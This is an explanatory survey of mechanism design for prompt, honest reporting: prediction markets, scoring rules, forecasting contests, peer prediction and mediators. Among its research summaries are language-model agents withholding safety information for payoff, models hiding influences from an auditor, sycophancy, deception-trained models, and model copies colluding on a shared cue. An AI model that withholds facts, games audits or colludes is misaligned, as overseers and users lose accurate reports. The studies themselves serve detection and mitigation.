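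In the game, each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying a fee and giving up the chance to earn a reward. It can then post a warning.

One experiment reduces this to a single decision. The agent can earn 0.35 for itself, or pay a fee *k* to obtain the warning, which wins the team a prize worth 1. If the agent receives a share α of the prize, paying is in its own interest only when

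α > 0.35 + *k*

With a fee of 0.10, helping costs 0.45 and gains the team 1, but an agent with a 40% share receives only 0.40 of that gain and so loses by helping. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the threshold at which helping became profitable, and always paid when it was just above. It stayed silent in the unprofitable cases because it was following its assigned objective, which was its own payoff. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying lowered its own payoff, although it correctly identified which choice would earn it more. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss but put its teammate's safety first.

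Fable 5 looked much less generous in the full game, where agents also had to post the warning and act on it. It sought the information 56% of the time when there was no fee and never when the fee was 0.40. One experiment therefore doesn't reliably show how willing a model is to bear costs for others.

Paying for information and passing it on are also separate steps. In the full game with a fee of 0.10, the small model Gemma-2-2B paid 78% of the time but successfully passed on a warning only 9% of the time. The fee can't explain that gap, since the model had already paid it.

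A good team result doesn't prove that agents shared anything, either. Malenfant used automatic prompt improvement to raise the success rate of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, from 22% to 100%, while its rate of seeking information fell from 51% to almost zero. In this version of the game, the option that looked most valuable was always unsafe, so the improved prompts told agents to avoid it. When Malenfant made the least valuable option unsafe instead, the success rate fell to zero.

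### Telling the causes apart

Before looking for a motive for silence, researchers need to check whether the agents shared the information. In *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents actively exchanged information but often failed to combine it, and the best of three models succeeded only 36.9% of the time. Chu and Shen check which facts reached the final decision-maker, then give the same model all the facts and see whether it answers correctly.

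If a fact did go unshared, changing one condition at a time can separate strategic withholding from the other causes:

| Other possible cause | What to change | If that is the cause | If the silence is strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Make finding and sending the fact free | The agent shares it | The agent still keeps quiet |
| Indifference | Offer a tiny bonus for sharing, then raise it | Even the tiny bonus works | The bonus works only once it exceeds the gain from silence |
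| Not noticing | Ask for that exact fact | The agent gives it | The agent evades, delays or lies |

Strategic silence should also become more common as it becomes more profitable, if everything else stays the same.

The requests in Yadav and colleagues' experiment could name the exact piece needed, and o3 truthfully answered only about 60% of them. Failing to notice what other agents needed is an unlikely explanation, unless o3 overlooked many of those messages. Yadav and colleagues tried only one bonus amount, so the bonus doesn't settle whether o3 was indifferent or thought it had something to gain. If a $1 bonus worked as well as a $1,000 one, that would suggest indifference. If o3 held out for a larger bonus, it probably meant what it wrote about bargaining chips.

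## Rules that reward prompt reporting

Agents that share a goal may only need to be asked for what they know. Forecasters who profit from their timing need different rules.

### Sealed reports

The simplest rule is for each forecaster to send a sealed report by a deadline, after which an organiser opens them all together. Forecasters can't copy each other's reports, and they gain nothing by waiting because no new information comes out before the deadline. This is how the farmers' secret vote avoided cascades.

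If the agents don't trust anyone to keep the reports secret, they can use a *commit-then-reveal* procedure. Before the deadline, each agent combines its forecast with a long random number and publishes a code computed from the two, which nobody can turn back into the forecast. After the deadline, it publishes the forecast and the random number, and the others check that they produce the same code. Without the random number, a rival could compute the code for every whole percentage and see which one matched.

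The second step is vulnerable because an agent that sees the others' forecasts and regrets its own can refuse to reveal it. A deposit that the agent forfeits by staying silent makes refusal expensive. Neither procedure stops agents from talking beforehand or stops one owner from sending several reports under different names.

The main drawback is that agents learn nothing from each other. Suppose that, in the market on whether both coins are heads, Alice and Bob each see that their own coin is heads. Each honestly reports 0.5, and an organiser who averages the reports also gets 0.5, although the answer is certainly yes.

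A second sealed round can recover some of this. Once Alice and Bob see each other's reports of 0.5, each can infer that both coins are heads and report 1. But if the organiser pays for improvements to a shared forecast, Alice has a reason to leave her coin out of her first report, so that only she knows the answer in the second round.

If the organiser instead scores every report separately with a proper scoring rule, Alice gains nothing from Bob's ignorance and does best by reporting honestly in both rounds. The patron must then pay every forecaster twice, including those who know nothing and copy the others in the second round. Forecasters also learn only what the first reports reveal. In the market on whether two fair coins match, every honest first report is 0.5, so a second round adds no information.

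### Paying less for late improvements

A market can also stay open but pay less for later moves. Dimitrov and Sami worked on this idea in 2008, and Chen and colleagues develop it in *Gaming Prediction Markets*. Their *discounted market scoring rule* multiplies the payment for the first move by 1, the second by δ, the third by δ² and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1.

In the two-coin market, Alice earns 0.311 bits by revealing her coin at once and 0.5 bits by staying silent until Bob has moved. If her last move earns only a fraction *d* of the usual amount, silence earns 0.5*d* bits, which is less than 0.311 when *d* is below about 0.62. Her last move is the third, so if rewards shrink by a factor δ with each move, *d* = δ² and revealing at once earns more when δ is below about 0.79.

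This comparison leaves out bluffing, in which Alice opens as if she had heads when she has tails. Under the logarithmic rule, the reward for a bluff that Bob believes has no upper limit, and discounting it to 62%, or even 6%, of its value doesn't create one. Complete honesty is therefore not an equilibrium at any discount, and Bob must allow for some bluffing.

The restricted game from earlier, in which Alice must open either honestly or as if she had heads, shows how much the discount helps. With tails, honesty earns her 0.415 bits. A bluff first loses her 0.585 bits, then half the time earns her *d* × log₂(1/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the forecast Bob leaves when he has heads. In equilibrium, honesty and bluffing must earn the same on average, so she bluffs with probability 1/(2^(2/*d*) − 1).

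| Pay for Alice's last move, as % of the usual amount | How often she bluffs when she has tails |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 62% | 12% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 25% | 0.4% |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that traders may still bluff under their rule. But they prove that when two traders with independent signals take turns indefinitely, the expected gap between the forecast and the pooled information shrinks exponentially.

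The two-coin example shows why a discount limits the gap. At the start, the forecast is missing 0.811 bits. Alice and Bob can each secure 0.311 bits by reporting honestly right away, so their combined expected reward in any equilibrium is at least 0.622. Suppose both traders move once per round, and each round's rewards are scaled to 62% of the previous round's. If *D* bits are still missing after the first round, the traders can together earn at most (0.811 − *D*) + 0.62*D*. This total can reach 0.622 only if *D* is at most about 0.5.

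### How steep the discount must be

Ban proposes a slightly different discount, in which each forecast's score keeps the weight that applied when the trader made the forecast. A trader who replaces forecast *r* with *r*′ receives *k*′*S*(*r*′) − *kS*(*r*), where *k*′ is the current weight and *k* is the earlier, larger one. When the payments are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, as in Hanson's original rule, so the patron's expected loss stays bounded. An automated dealer can run the market by making trades more expensive as time passes.

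Ban argues that Chen and colleagues' version fails to make traders truthful because it is not a true market scoring rule. But in the three-move game, both versions give Alice the same incentive. Her pay includes the score of her opening forecast, multiplied by the high weight, minus the score of Bob's forecast, multiplied by the low weight.

The scoring rule matters more here. Quadratic scores have a lower limit, so a lie can lower Bob's score by only a limited amount. In the two-coin market, any misleading opening, whether a bluff, a partial hint or silence, lowers Bob's expected score by exactly twice as much as it lowers the score of Alice's opening forecast. Under the quadratic rule, Alice therefore does best to report honestly at once if later scores count for less than half as much. Under the logarithmic rule, no discount is steep enough to make immediate honesty her best choice, because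 the damage to Bob's score has no limit.

Other kinds of evidence suit the logarithmic rule better. Ban works out the discount needed when forecasters' errors follow a normal distribution. If Alice and Bob are equally accurate and have no other information, an early forecast must count at least

1/(2(1 + ρ))

times as much as a later one, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. No discount is needed if ρ is −0.5 or higher. If ρ is −0.9, so that one usually overshoots when the other undershoots, early forecasts must count five times as much. At −1, the errors cancel completely and no discount works. Ban's expert who waited from Sunday to Tuesday had the same kind of evidence, since two different signals gave the exact answer.

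A designer rarely knows ρ. Ban suggests basing the discount on the number of forecasts made instead of the time elapsed. The discount would then be steep just after important news, when traders have most to gain by misleading each other, and slight in quiet periods. The designer could also reset the discount at unannounced times, so that late forecasts don't become almost worthless. Ban admits that some of this advice is speculative.

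Ban's rule makes a small payment to anyone who repeats the current forecast, even if they know nothing. More seriously, discounts in general discourage research. In the example based on Kendall's model, a trader expected to make £20 from a quick signal and £23 from slower research. A 15% cut in late profits reduces the £23 to £19.55, so the trader skips the research. Getting Alice to reveal her coin took a 38% cut, which would also make this trader skip the research.

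### Paying the same whenever the report arrives

Another approach is to make an agent's pay independent of when it reports. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) first state that traders in an ordinary scoring-rule market are truthful when they report in a fixed order, each reports only once and can't influence others in any other way, and each believes that taking account of others' views won't lower its own pay. Ghoneim and Williamson then design markets that don't need these conditions.

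In their example, a market opens at 0.5. Trader A believes the probability is 0.4, and trader B believes it is 0.7. At £100 stakes, A expects £2.01 for moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.4, but £19.20 for moving it from 0.7 to 0.4. A would therefore like B to report first. Their rule pays each trader as if it had reported right after whichever of the market's forecasts would have been most profitable for it to follow. A then expects £19.20 whether it reports before or after B.

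A trader could still gain by misleading others into making bad forecasts. To prevent this, the full version asks each trader for two forecasts, one based only on its own evidence and one that also uses what it has heard. It then measures each trader's reports against other traders' forecasts of the first kind, which the trader can't influence.

This costs the patron more, because traders no longer cover each other's payments. The worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of traders, and Ghoneim and Williamson argue that dropping the conditions can't cost less than this. With the logarithmic rule, even a single payment has no upper limit, because the forecast used for comparison might be arbitrarily close to 0. Traders who know nothing can also make money by repeating the current forecast, because they earn as much as if they had corrected a much worse one.

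Their proof assumes that a trader can't change what it learns by changing when it reports. The rule removes the gain from waiting for a worse forecast to correct, but a trader can still gain by waiting to learn more. In the two-coin market, Alice waits because she can learn from Bob's report whether he has heads. She would still earn more by waiting under their rule, since she could then answer with certainty.

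### Paying for what the information is worth

Some traders report too quickly or spend too much on speed. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) gives the example of "courtsiders", whom gamblers pay to attend tennis matches and send back scores a few seconds before the broadcast. The scores would have reached the market almost immediately anyway, so the effort is mostly wasted.

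A version of their model shows how much a race can waste. Suppose an answer is worth £100 to a patron, and each of three forecasters can spend £33.33 to be certain of finding it, or half that for a 50% chance. If the whole £100 goes to whoever is first, with ties broken at random, all three spend the £33.33, and their total spending equals the answer's full value.

Schoenebeck and colleagues' *Fair Prediction Market* collects everyone's reports at once and pays each forecaster for the improvement they would have made by reporting last. In this example, a forecaster who finds the answer earns £100 if nobody else finds it and nothing otherwise. Each forecaster then spends about £14 for a 42% chance of finding it. At least one succeeds 81% of the time, and the net gain is about £38.

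That is the best possible result if all three forecasters behave alike. Letting only one take part would do better, with a net gain of about £67. Schoenebeck and colleagues acknowledge that plans in which agents behave differently from one another can beat their solution.

Their second design, the *Marginal Value Prediction market*, lets reports arrive at different times. The patron specifies how much an accurate forecast is worth at each moment. Each agent may report once. After the outcome is known, the market calculates what the forecast would have been at every moment without that agent's report, and pays the agent the difference in value between the actual forecasts and these hypothetical ones.

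Suppose, in the example of the two witnesses to one coin, that the patron uses the forecast for ten days, each bit of information is worth £10 a day, and Bob reports after four days. If Alice reports immediately, her evidence adds 0.278 bits a day until Bob reports and 0.182 bits a day afterwards, so she earns about £22. If she waits until Bob has reported, she earns only about £11, for the last six days. Unlike in Hanson's market, she keeps earning from an early report after others have reported, so waiting only shortens the time she is paid for.

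Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that their market has an equilibrium in which agents report honestly and immediately and put the right amount of effort into research, again provided they all behave alike. The proof requires signals that are equally informative and independent given the outcome. Agents report how strongly their evidence favours each answer, and the market multiplies the odds accordingly.

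If the signals don't meet this requirement, the multiplication gives the wrong forecast. In the two-coin market, each report of heads triples the odds that both coins are heads. Two reports therefore raise the odds from 1 to 3 to 3 to 1, a forecast of 75%, even though both coins are certain to be heads. If Alice and Bob had spoken to the same witness, multiplying would count that witness twice and give a forecast of 94% instead of the correct 80%. Copies of one language model that tend to make the same mistakes could cause a similar error.

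In an ordinary market that uses the quadratic rule, agents can have a reason to wait even when their signals are conditionally independent. In Schoenebeck and colleagues' example, an event has a 2% prior probability and each signal is right 80% of the time. One or two signals barely change the forecast, so the third report earns almost four times as much as the first. Chen and colleagues showed that traders with conditionally independent signals hurry to report, but their result was for the logarithmic rule.

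### Trading in batches

Financial traders also spend heavily on speed. Schoenebeck and colleagues cite a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that cut a signal's round-trip time from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the exchanges' rule of processing orders one at a time as they arrive. They propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at a single price.

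Suppose news raises the fair price of a share from 40p to 60p while an offer to sell at 40p is still open. In a continuous market, the fastest buyer takes the offer and makes 20p a share. In a batch auction, every buyer who hears the news before the batch closes can compete for the share, so the price rises towards 60p. The seller also has time to withdraw the offer.

A head start still helps if the news comes just before a batch closes. The cable's one-way advantage is about 0.7 milliseconds, so with batches a tenth of a second long, that advantage would determine who gets an order into the batch less than 1% of the time. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that batching would probably make markets less vulnerable to miniature flash crashes, because more orders would be waiting at each price.

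*The Case For Alternative Ordering Mechanisms in Prediction Markets*, by humaninvariant, says that the four largest prediction-market platforms mostly process orders first come, first served, and proposes a form of batch auction for them. The case for batches is in some ways stronger there than on a stock exchange. Few people make a better decision because an election forecast moved a second earlier, so batches could last for minutes or even a day. Long batches would also bring together the few traders in a thin market and let people leave orders open with less risk that someone would exploit them after news broke.

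But long batches would not suit people who bet during a live match or need to sell immediately. They could also make dealers more cautious, because a dealer in a daily auction has to commit to a larger amount before learning anything about the buyers. In a continuous market, the dealer can sell a few shares first and raise the price if the buyer comes back for more.

Long batches can also give traders a reason to hold back their orders until the last moment, if the exchange shows them the likely price before the batch closes. Hiding the price until the close prevents this, but then the auction works like a round of sealed reports. Batches also don't stop an informed trader from spreading orders over several auctions, as the trader in Kyle's model does.

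### Interest on long bets

Traders may also stay out of a market because it ties up their money for too long. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and a trader thinks it has a 60% chance of paying $1. The expected profit is 10 cents whether the market closes tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, 50 cents in a bond paying 4% a year would earn nearly 11 cents with no risk, so the trader is better off buying the bond and returning to the market when the event is closer.

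*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tests the remedy of paying interest on open bets, which the platforms Kalshi and Polymarket have already adopted. Maresca simulated 400 markets, each with ten GPT-5.2 traders who had $10,000 apiece. The true probability of the event was 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws made with that probability. After ten rounds of trading, the traders divided their remaining cash between a safe investment and a risky one. Maresca varied whether the event was four days or two years away and whether bets earned interest at the safe rate.

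| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the final price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Interest had a large effect on how much money traders put into the market, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. Maresca estimates that interest removed 83% of the extra error caused by the longer wait, though given the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about an eighth to all of it. The extra error was also small to begin with, at 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in the theoretical model Maresca adapted.

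The experiment doesn't directly test whether interest makes traders enter earlier. All ten rounds took place at the start, and the two-year wait existed only in the prompt, so no trader could buy the safe investment and come back later. Maresca also left out traders with low risk tolerance, because in trial runs they rarely took part. Real markets have such traders, and interest might attract fewer of them.

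Interest also doesn't fully compensate for tying up money. The platforms pay it on a bet's current market value, so a trader whose shares fall from 50 to 25 cents earns half as much interest while the price is down, even if it later recovers. Interest doesn't affect the other reasons for delay either, so Alice would still wait to learn about Bob's coin if her bet earned 4% a year.

### Matching the rule to the problem

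A rule that helps in a waiting game can do harm in a race.

| Rule | In a race | In a waiting game |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed reports | Remove the reward for being first | Remove the gain from watching others |
| Discounted scores | Encourage more haste | Help if the discount is steep enough |
| Ghoneim and Williamson's markets | Remove the reward for being first | Help unless agents are waiting to learn something |
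| Payment by marginal value | Reduces wasted effort | Helps if the market can combine the evidence correctly |
| Batch auctions | Remove the advantage of a tiny head start | Do little |
| Interest on bets | Does little | Removes one reason to enter late |

A designer often can't tell whether agents will race or wait, because that depends on how their signals are related. Sealed reports are then the safest choice, since they discourage both racing and waiting. A discount is riskier because, if the signals turn out to be substitutes, the agents were already going to hurry, and the discount gives them another reason to cut their research short.

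## Rules that reward truthful reporting

If an organiser collects sealed reports and pays each forecaster by a proper scoring rule, timing stops mattering. But forecasters will report honestly only if they want the highest expected score. Some would rather finish first in a ranking or get a particular decision made.

### Contests that reward exaggeration

Most forecasting competitions add up each entrant's scores and give the prize to whoever has the best total. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

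Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

Some real contestants choose their forecasts strategically. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the platform Kaggle to predict American college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

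Exaggeration can sometimes help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. When each forecaster holds only part of the evidence, the average of their honest forecasts tends to be too cautious, and exaggeration corrects for that. But the organiser can also combine honest forecasts using better methods than a simple average.

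Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best, whatever the other entrants report, if it picks its winner without using chance. There are only a few possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some changes to a report can't affect the result. They therefore propose a lottery. With *n* forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each wins with probability

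1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

A forecaster can't affect the other forecasters' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. With the quadratic rule, the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports it honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

However, the lottery only slightly favours skilled forecasters. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins. But under this version, honesty is best only for forecasters who wouldn't change their beliefs about one event after learning about another.

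The number of events needed can be large. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that it grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, compared with log *n* for an ordinary contest among honest forecasters. They know of no meaningful competition that has used either the lottery or a later method that adds random noise to the scores.

Srinivasan and colleagues' own proposal has no random element. It compares each forecast with the best combination of the other entrants' forecasts, calculated after the results are known. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 6% scores badly against the outcome but well against a combined forecast of 4%. On past data, this method predicted who would do well on new questions better than the standard ranking did. They prove that honesty can be an equilibrium when the contest compares forecasts with the exact true probability,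 but their method only estimates that probability, and they found its incentives hard to analyse directly.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Changing the prize doesn't help if a forecaster cares about what people do with the forecast. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, imagine a health agency that orders flu vaccine according to a market's forecast of the coming season. A vaccine maker that trades in this market profits from a higher forecast, so other traders have reason to distrust the company. It may still be able to prove that it is telling the truth if everyone knows about its stake.

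Suppose the company's research puts the chance of a severe season at either 40% or 80%, and convincing the market that it is 80% would bring in £50,000 of extra profit. The market uses the logarithmic rule with stakes of £100,000. A company that believes 40% would lose about £38,000 on average by reporting 80%, so it would profit from lying. Reporting 85% would cost it about £53,000, more than the £50,000 it would gain. A company that believes 80% would lose only about £900 on average by reporting 85%. The other traders can therefore infer that a company reporting 85% believes 80%, and they move the forecast back to 80%.

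Equilibria like this exist only for some combinations of beliefs and stakes. Chen and colleagues also find equilibria in which the company makes the same report whatever it knows, so the market loses the company's information. And if the other traders aren't sure whether the company has a stake, no equilibrium reveals all the information once the possible stake is large enough. In the example, a company without a stake would report 80%, and a company with one would pay £38,000 to look like a company without one.

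Manipulation has had limited effects in the cases that Chen and colleagues cite. In a laboratory market run by Hanson and others, half the traders stood to earn more if prices were higher. These traders tried to push prices up, but the others knew they were present and counteracted them, and accuracy didn't suffer. Before the 1999 Berlin state election, a party urged its members to buy its shares in a betting market, which moved the price temporarily.

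*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) proposes a procedure for groups whose members both forecast the effects of projects and vote on which to carry out. The procedure makes the forecasting stakes so large that a member would lose more by distorting a forecast than any one member could gain from the decision.

A second problem is that an organiser can score forecasts only for the project that goes ahead, so members might vote for whichever project they expect to earn most from forecasting. Monroe and Waggoner therefore use the vote to set each project's probability of being chosen, and scale up the payments for unlikely projects. Forecasts about a project with a 25% chance pay four times as much if it is chosen, so votes don't affect expected forecasting income. With two projects, the result approaches the best possible one as the total benefit grows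 relative to the largest individual interest. The procedure is less useful where one member has most of the stake, as the vaccine maker does. It also requires some information about members' values and a way to measure each project's effects.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Some questions, such as whether an essay is good, never have an outcome to score answers against. *Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores each person's report against another person's report instead.

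Suppose two reviewers read an essay whose quality is equally likely to be high or low. Each forms an impression that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so their impressions match 68% of the time. When a reviewer says "high", the organiser treats this as a 68% forecast that the other will also say "high", and pays the logarithmic score of that forecast. If the other reviewer is honest, the expected scores are

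- Honest: 0.68 × ln 0.68 + 0.32 × ln 0.32 ≈ −0.627
- Lying: 0.32 × ln 0.68 + 0.68 × ln 0.32 ≈ −0.898

So honest reporting is an equilibrium, even though nobody ever learns how good the essay is. But it is also an equilibrium for both reviewers to always say "high" without reading the essay. Their reports then match every time, and each reviewer scores ln 0.68, or −0.386, which is higher than the score from honest reporting.

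Peer prediction also fails if a reviewer's report is compared with something unrelated to the reviewer's own impression. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted economic theory, describes a rejected scheme that could not reward honest grading because it compared grades with a figure constructed to be independent of what the grader had seen.

One way to discourage reviewers from always saying "high" is a *multi-task* rule, which compares their reports across many essays. It pays reviewers based on how often their reports match on the same essay, minus how often they match on different essays. Honest reviewers match 68% of the time on the same essay and 50% on different ones, a difference of 18 points. Reviewers who always say "high" match 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

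The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec published in 2004, also asks each reviewer to predict how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted:

information score = ln(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate *prediction score* rewards accurate predictions. In a large honest group, 80% say "high" if the essay is good. Reviewers who liked it predict 68% and those who didn't predict 32%, so the average prediction is about 58.5%. "High" then earns ln(0.80/0.585), or 0.31, while "low" earns −0.62. A reviewer who liked the essay thinks there is an 80% chance that it is good, and so expects 0.13 from saying "high" and −0.43 from saying "low".

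| | Peer prediction | Multi-task (points) | Truth serum (information score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | −0.627 | 18 | 0.13 |
| One reviewer lies | −0.898 | −18 | −0.43 |
| Everyone always says "high" | −0.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone calls the longer half of the essays "high" | −0.386 | 50 | 0 |

In the last row, the multi-task rule pays reviewers who judge by length far more than honest reviewers, because their reports always match on the same essay but only half the time on different ones. People would probably have to talk to settle on such a cue, but copies of one language model have the same training and read the same prompt, so they may all default to the same answer or the same cue without communicating.

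The truth serum gives a total score of zero when all reviewers give the same answer and expect to agree. But if answers and predictions have equal weight, honest reviewers also average zero, because they lose as much on their predictions as they gain on their answers. Honest reviewers score higher only if the organiser gives predictions less weight. None of these rules distinguishes honest reviewers from a group that always reports the opposite of what it thinks, because both produce the same pattern of matches.

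### The truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train models against *sycophancy*, the habit of adopting whatever opinion the user has expressed. After a user had given an opinion, a small model, SmolLM3-3B, answered each true-or-false question 64 times. Each response included a prediction, and the 64 responses served as the group of reviewers. After training, the share of answers that changed when a user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the reward never used the correct answers.

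The results were weaker with four other small models. Only one showed a significant reduction on these questions, and Mytsyk and colleagues had to pick a version from partway through its training because the model later collapsed onto a single answer. SmolLM3-3B also collapsed when they removed the prediction score. While answers are converging, the winning answer is more common than predicted, so it earns a bonus. Once every response is the same, they all earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model away from that answer.

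It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the incentive the theory describes. Rewarding predictions alone worked nearly as well as the full truth serum, even though that reward does not directly affect which answer a response should give. A variant with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups did not significantly reduce sycophancy.

### Can a weak model catch a strong one lying?

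Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to judge models that may be too capable for anyone to check. Several participant models answer a question. An "expert", which can be a much smaller model, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant earns

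ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps the expert predict what others will say, including where they will go wrong.

In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

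Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones, using 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies heavily on what it reads because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions.

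Size doesn't fully explain the results, though. When Qwen2.5-7B played both an honest and a deceptive participant, an expert with 1.5 billion parameters gave the honest one the higher score on 77% of questions. The rate was 44%, below chance, with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

The method also works better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method did best in subjects where answers are often easy to check by other means.

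The rule's other weakness is collusion. In theory, honest reporting scores at least as well as any other equilibrium, but that assumes the expert's predictions account for how the participants behave. In the essay example, an honest reviewer would average 0.07 under this rule. Two reviewers who always said "high" would each score zero if the expert accounted for their strategy, but 0.31 if it treated their reports as honest. The experts in these experiments were fixed models that did not learn about the participants. When at least two of four participants were deceptive, an expert with 7 billion parameters gave the deceptive participants higher scores than the honest ones. A much smaller expert still favoured honest participants when two of the four were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were.

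### A mediator that keeps secrets

Peer prediction can't reveal a bargainer's reservation price if the two sides' values are independent, because one side's reservation price is no evidence about the other's. A trusted mediator could instead hear both sides in private and propose a deal without passing on what either said.

Secrecy alone doesn't make people honest with the mediator. If the mediator asks the buyer and seller for their limits and proposes the midpoint, a buyer who would pay £600 has the same reason to say £483 as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game, because the two games are the same. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies to bargaining through a mediator.

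A mediator has a better chance of getting truthful reports once the price is settled. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) describe a buyer who urgently needs a web domain but hides her deadline during the negotiation, because the seller could use it to hold out for more money. After the two agree on a price, she can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko also cite a procurement experiment in which 42% of suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred location when asked before the auction, compared with 94% of winning suppliers when asked afterwards.

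Yang and Nyarko tested this with pairs of people negotiating the sale of a web domain. After a pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer. Only 12 of the original agreements had any terms besides the price. People who had GPT-4.1 as a mediator rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people without a mediator.

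Some of that difference may come from the attention people got in the interviews, since the comparison group wasn't interviewed. The acceptance rate is firmer evidence that the mediator found terms acceptable to both sides. But the two sides may not have been hiding those terms. People haggling over a price can easily forget to discuss who will handle the transfer, and if that happened here, a checklist might have worked as well. The mediator also arrived too late to help pairs who failed to agree on a price.

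A mediator that can check facts could do more. In the example of the disputed territory, a trusted inspector could confirm that country B's army was strong without revealing the army's weak point, so B would have no reason to keep inspectors out and go to war.

### Whether language models respond to payment

Payment rules work on agents that want the payment. A language model has no use for money, so it may or may not treat a payment described in a prompt as a goal.

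*Artificial Effort* (2026) found that offering models money to solve puzzles had no significant effect on their performance. It argues that a model has no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computation. This argument is less convincing for models that reason before answering, because they can vary how long they reason. But an agent that already has a signal doesn't need more effort to report it honestly, so a payment that makes lying profitable might still affect a model's reports even if a bonus for hard work doesn't affect its performance.

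Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested choices of this kind in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model answers a question and reports how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A checker can test a part by changing it a few times and seeing how often the answer changes, but it lacks the resources to test every part. A proper scoring rule then scores the model on the squared gap between its report and the test result.

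The rule still fails if the checker tests mainly the parts the model reported as important. Suppose a part changes the answer half the time and the checker would test it three times. An honest report of 0.5 loses about 0.08 on average, because three tests give only a rough estimate. A report of 0 avoids the tests and loses nothing. If the checker tested the part regardless of the report, a report of 0 would lose about 0.33. In simulations with a perfectly rational agent, reserving 10% of the tests for parts chosen independently of the report made about 98% of reports honest.

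Zhang and colleagues then gave the choice to five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models overwhelmingly hid the influences under the first rule and reported them honestly under the second. When the prompt only described the rules, they chose the honest report much less often. So a proper scoring rule may do little to make a model report honestly unless the model is also told that honesty has the highest expected payoff.

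A model that picks the largest number in a table may be following what it takes to be an instruction rather than responding to the payoff. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) distinguishes these explanations by comparing how far models shift their reports when given a goal and when given a payoff with the same target. Models also differ in how much weight they give to a stated payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 differed in this way in Malenfant's experiment, as did other models when Yadav and colleagues offered bonuses for sharing facts.

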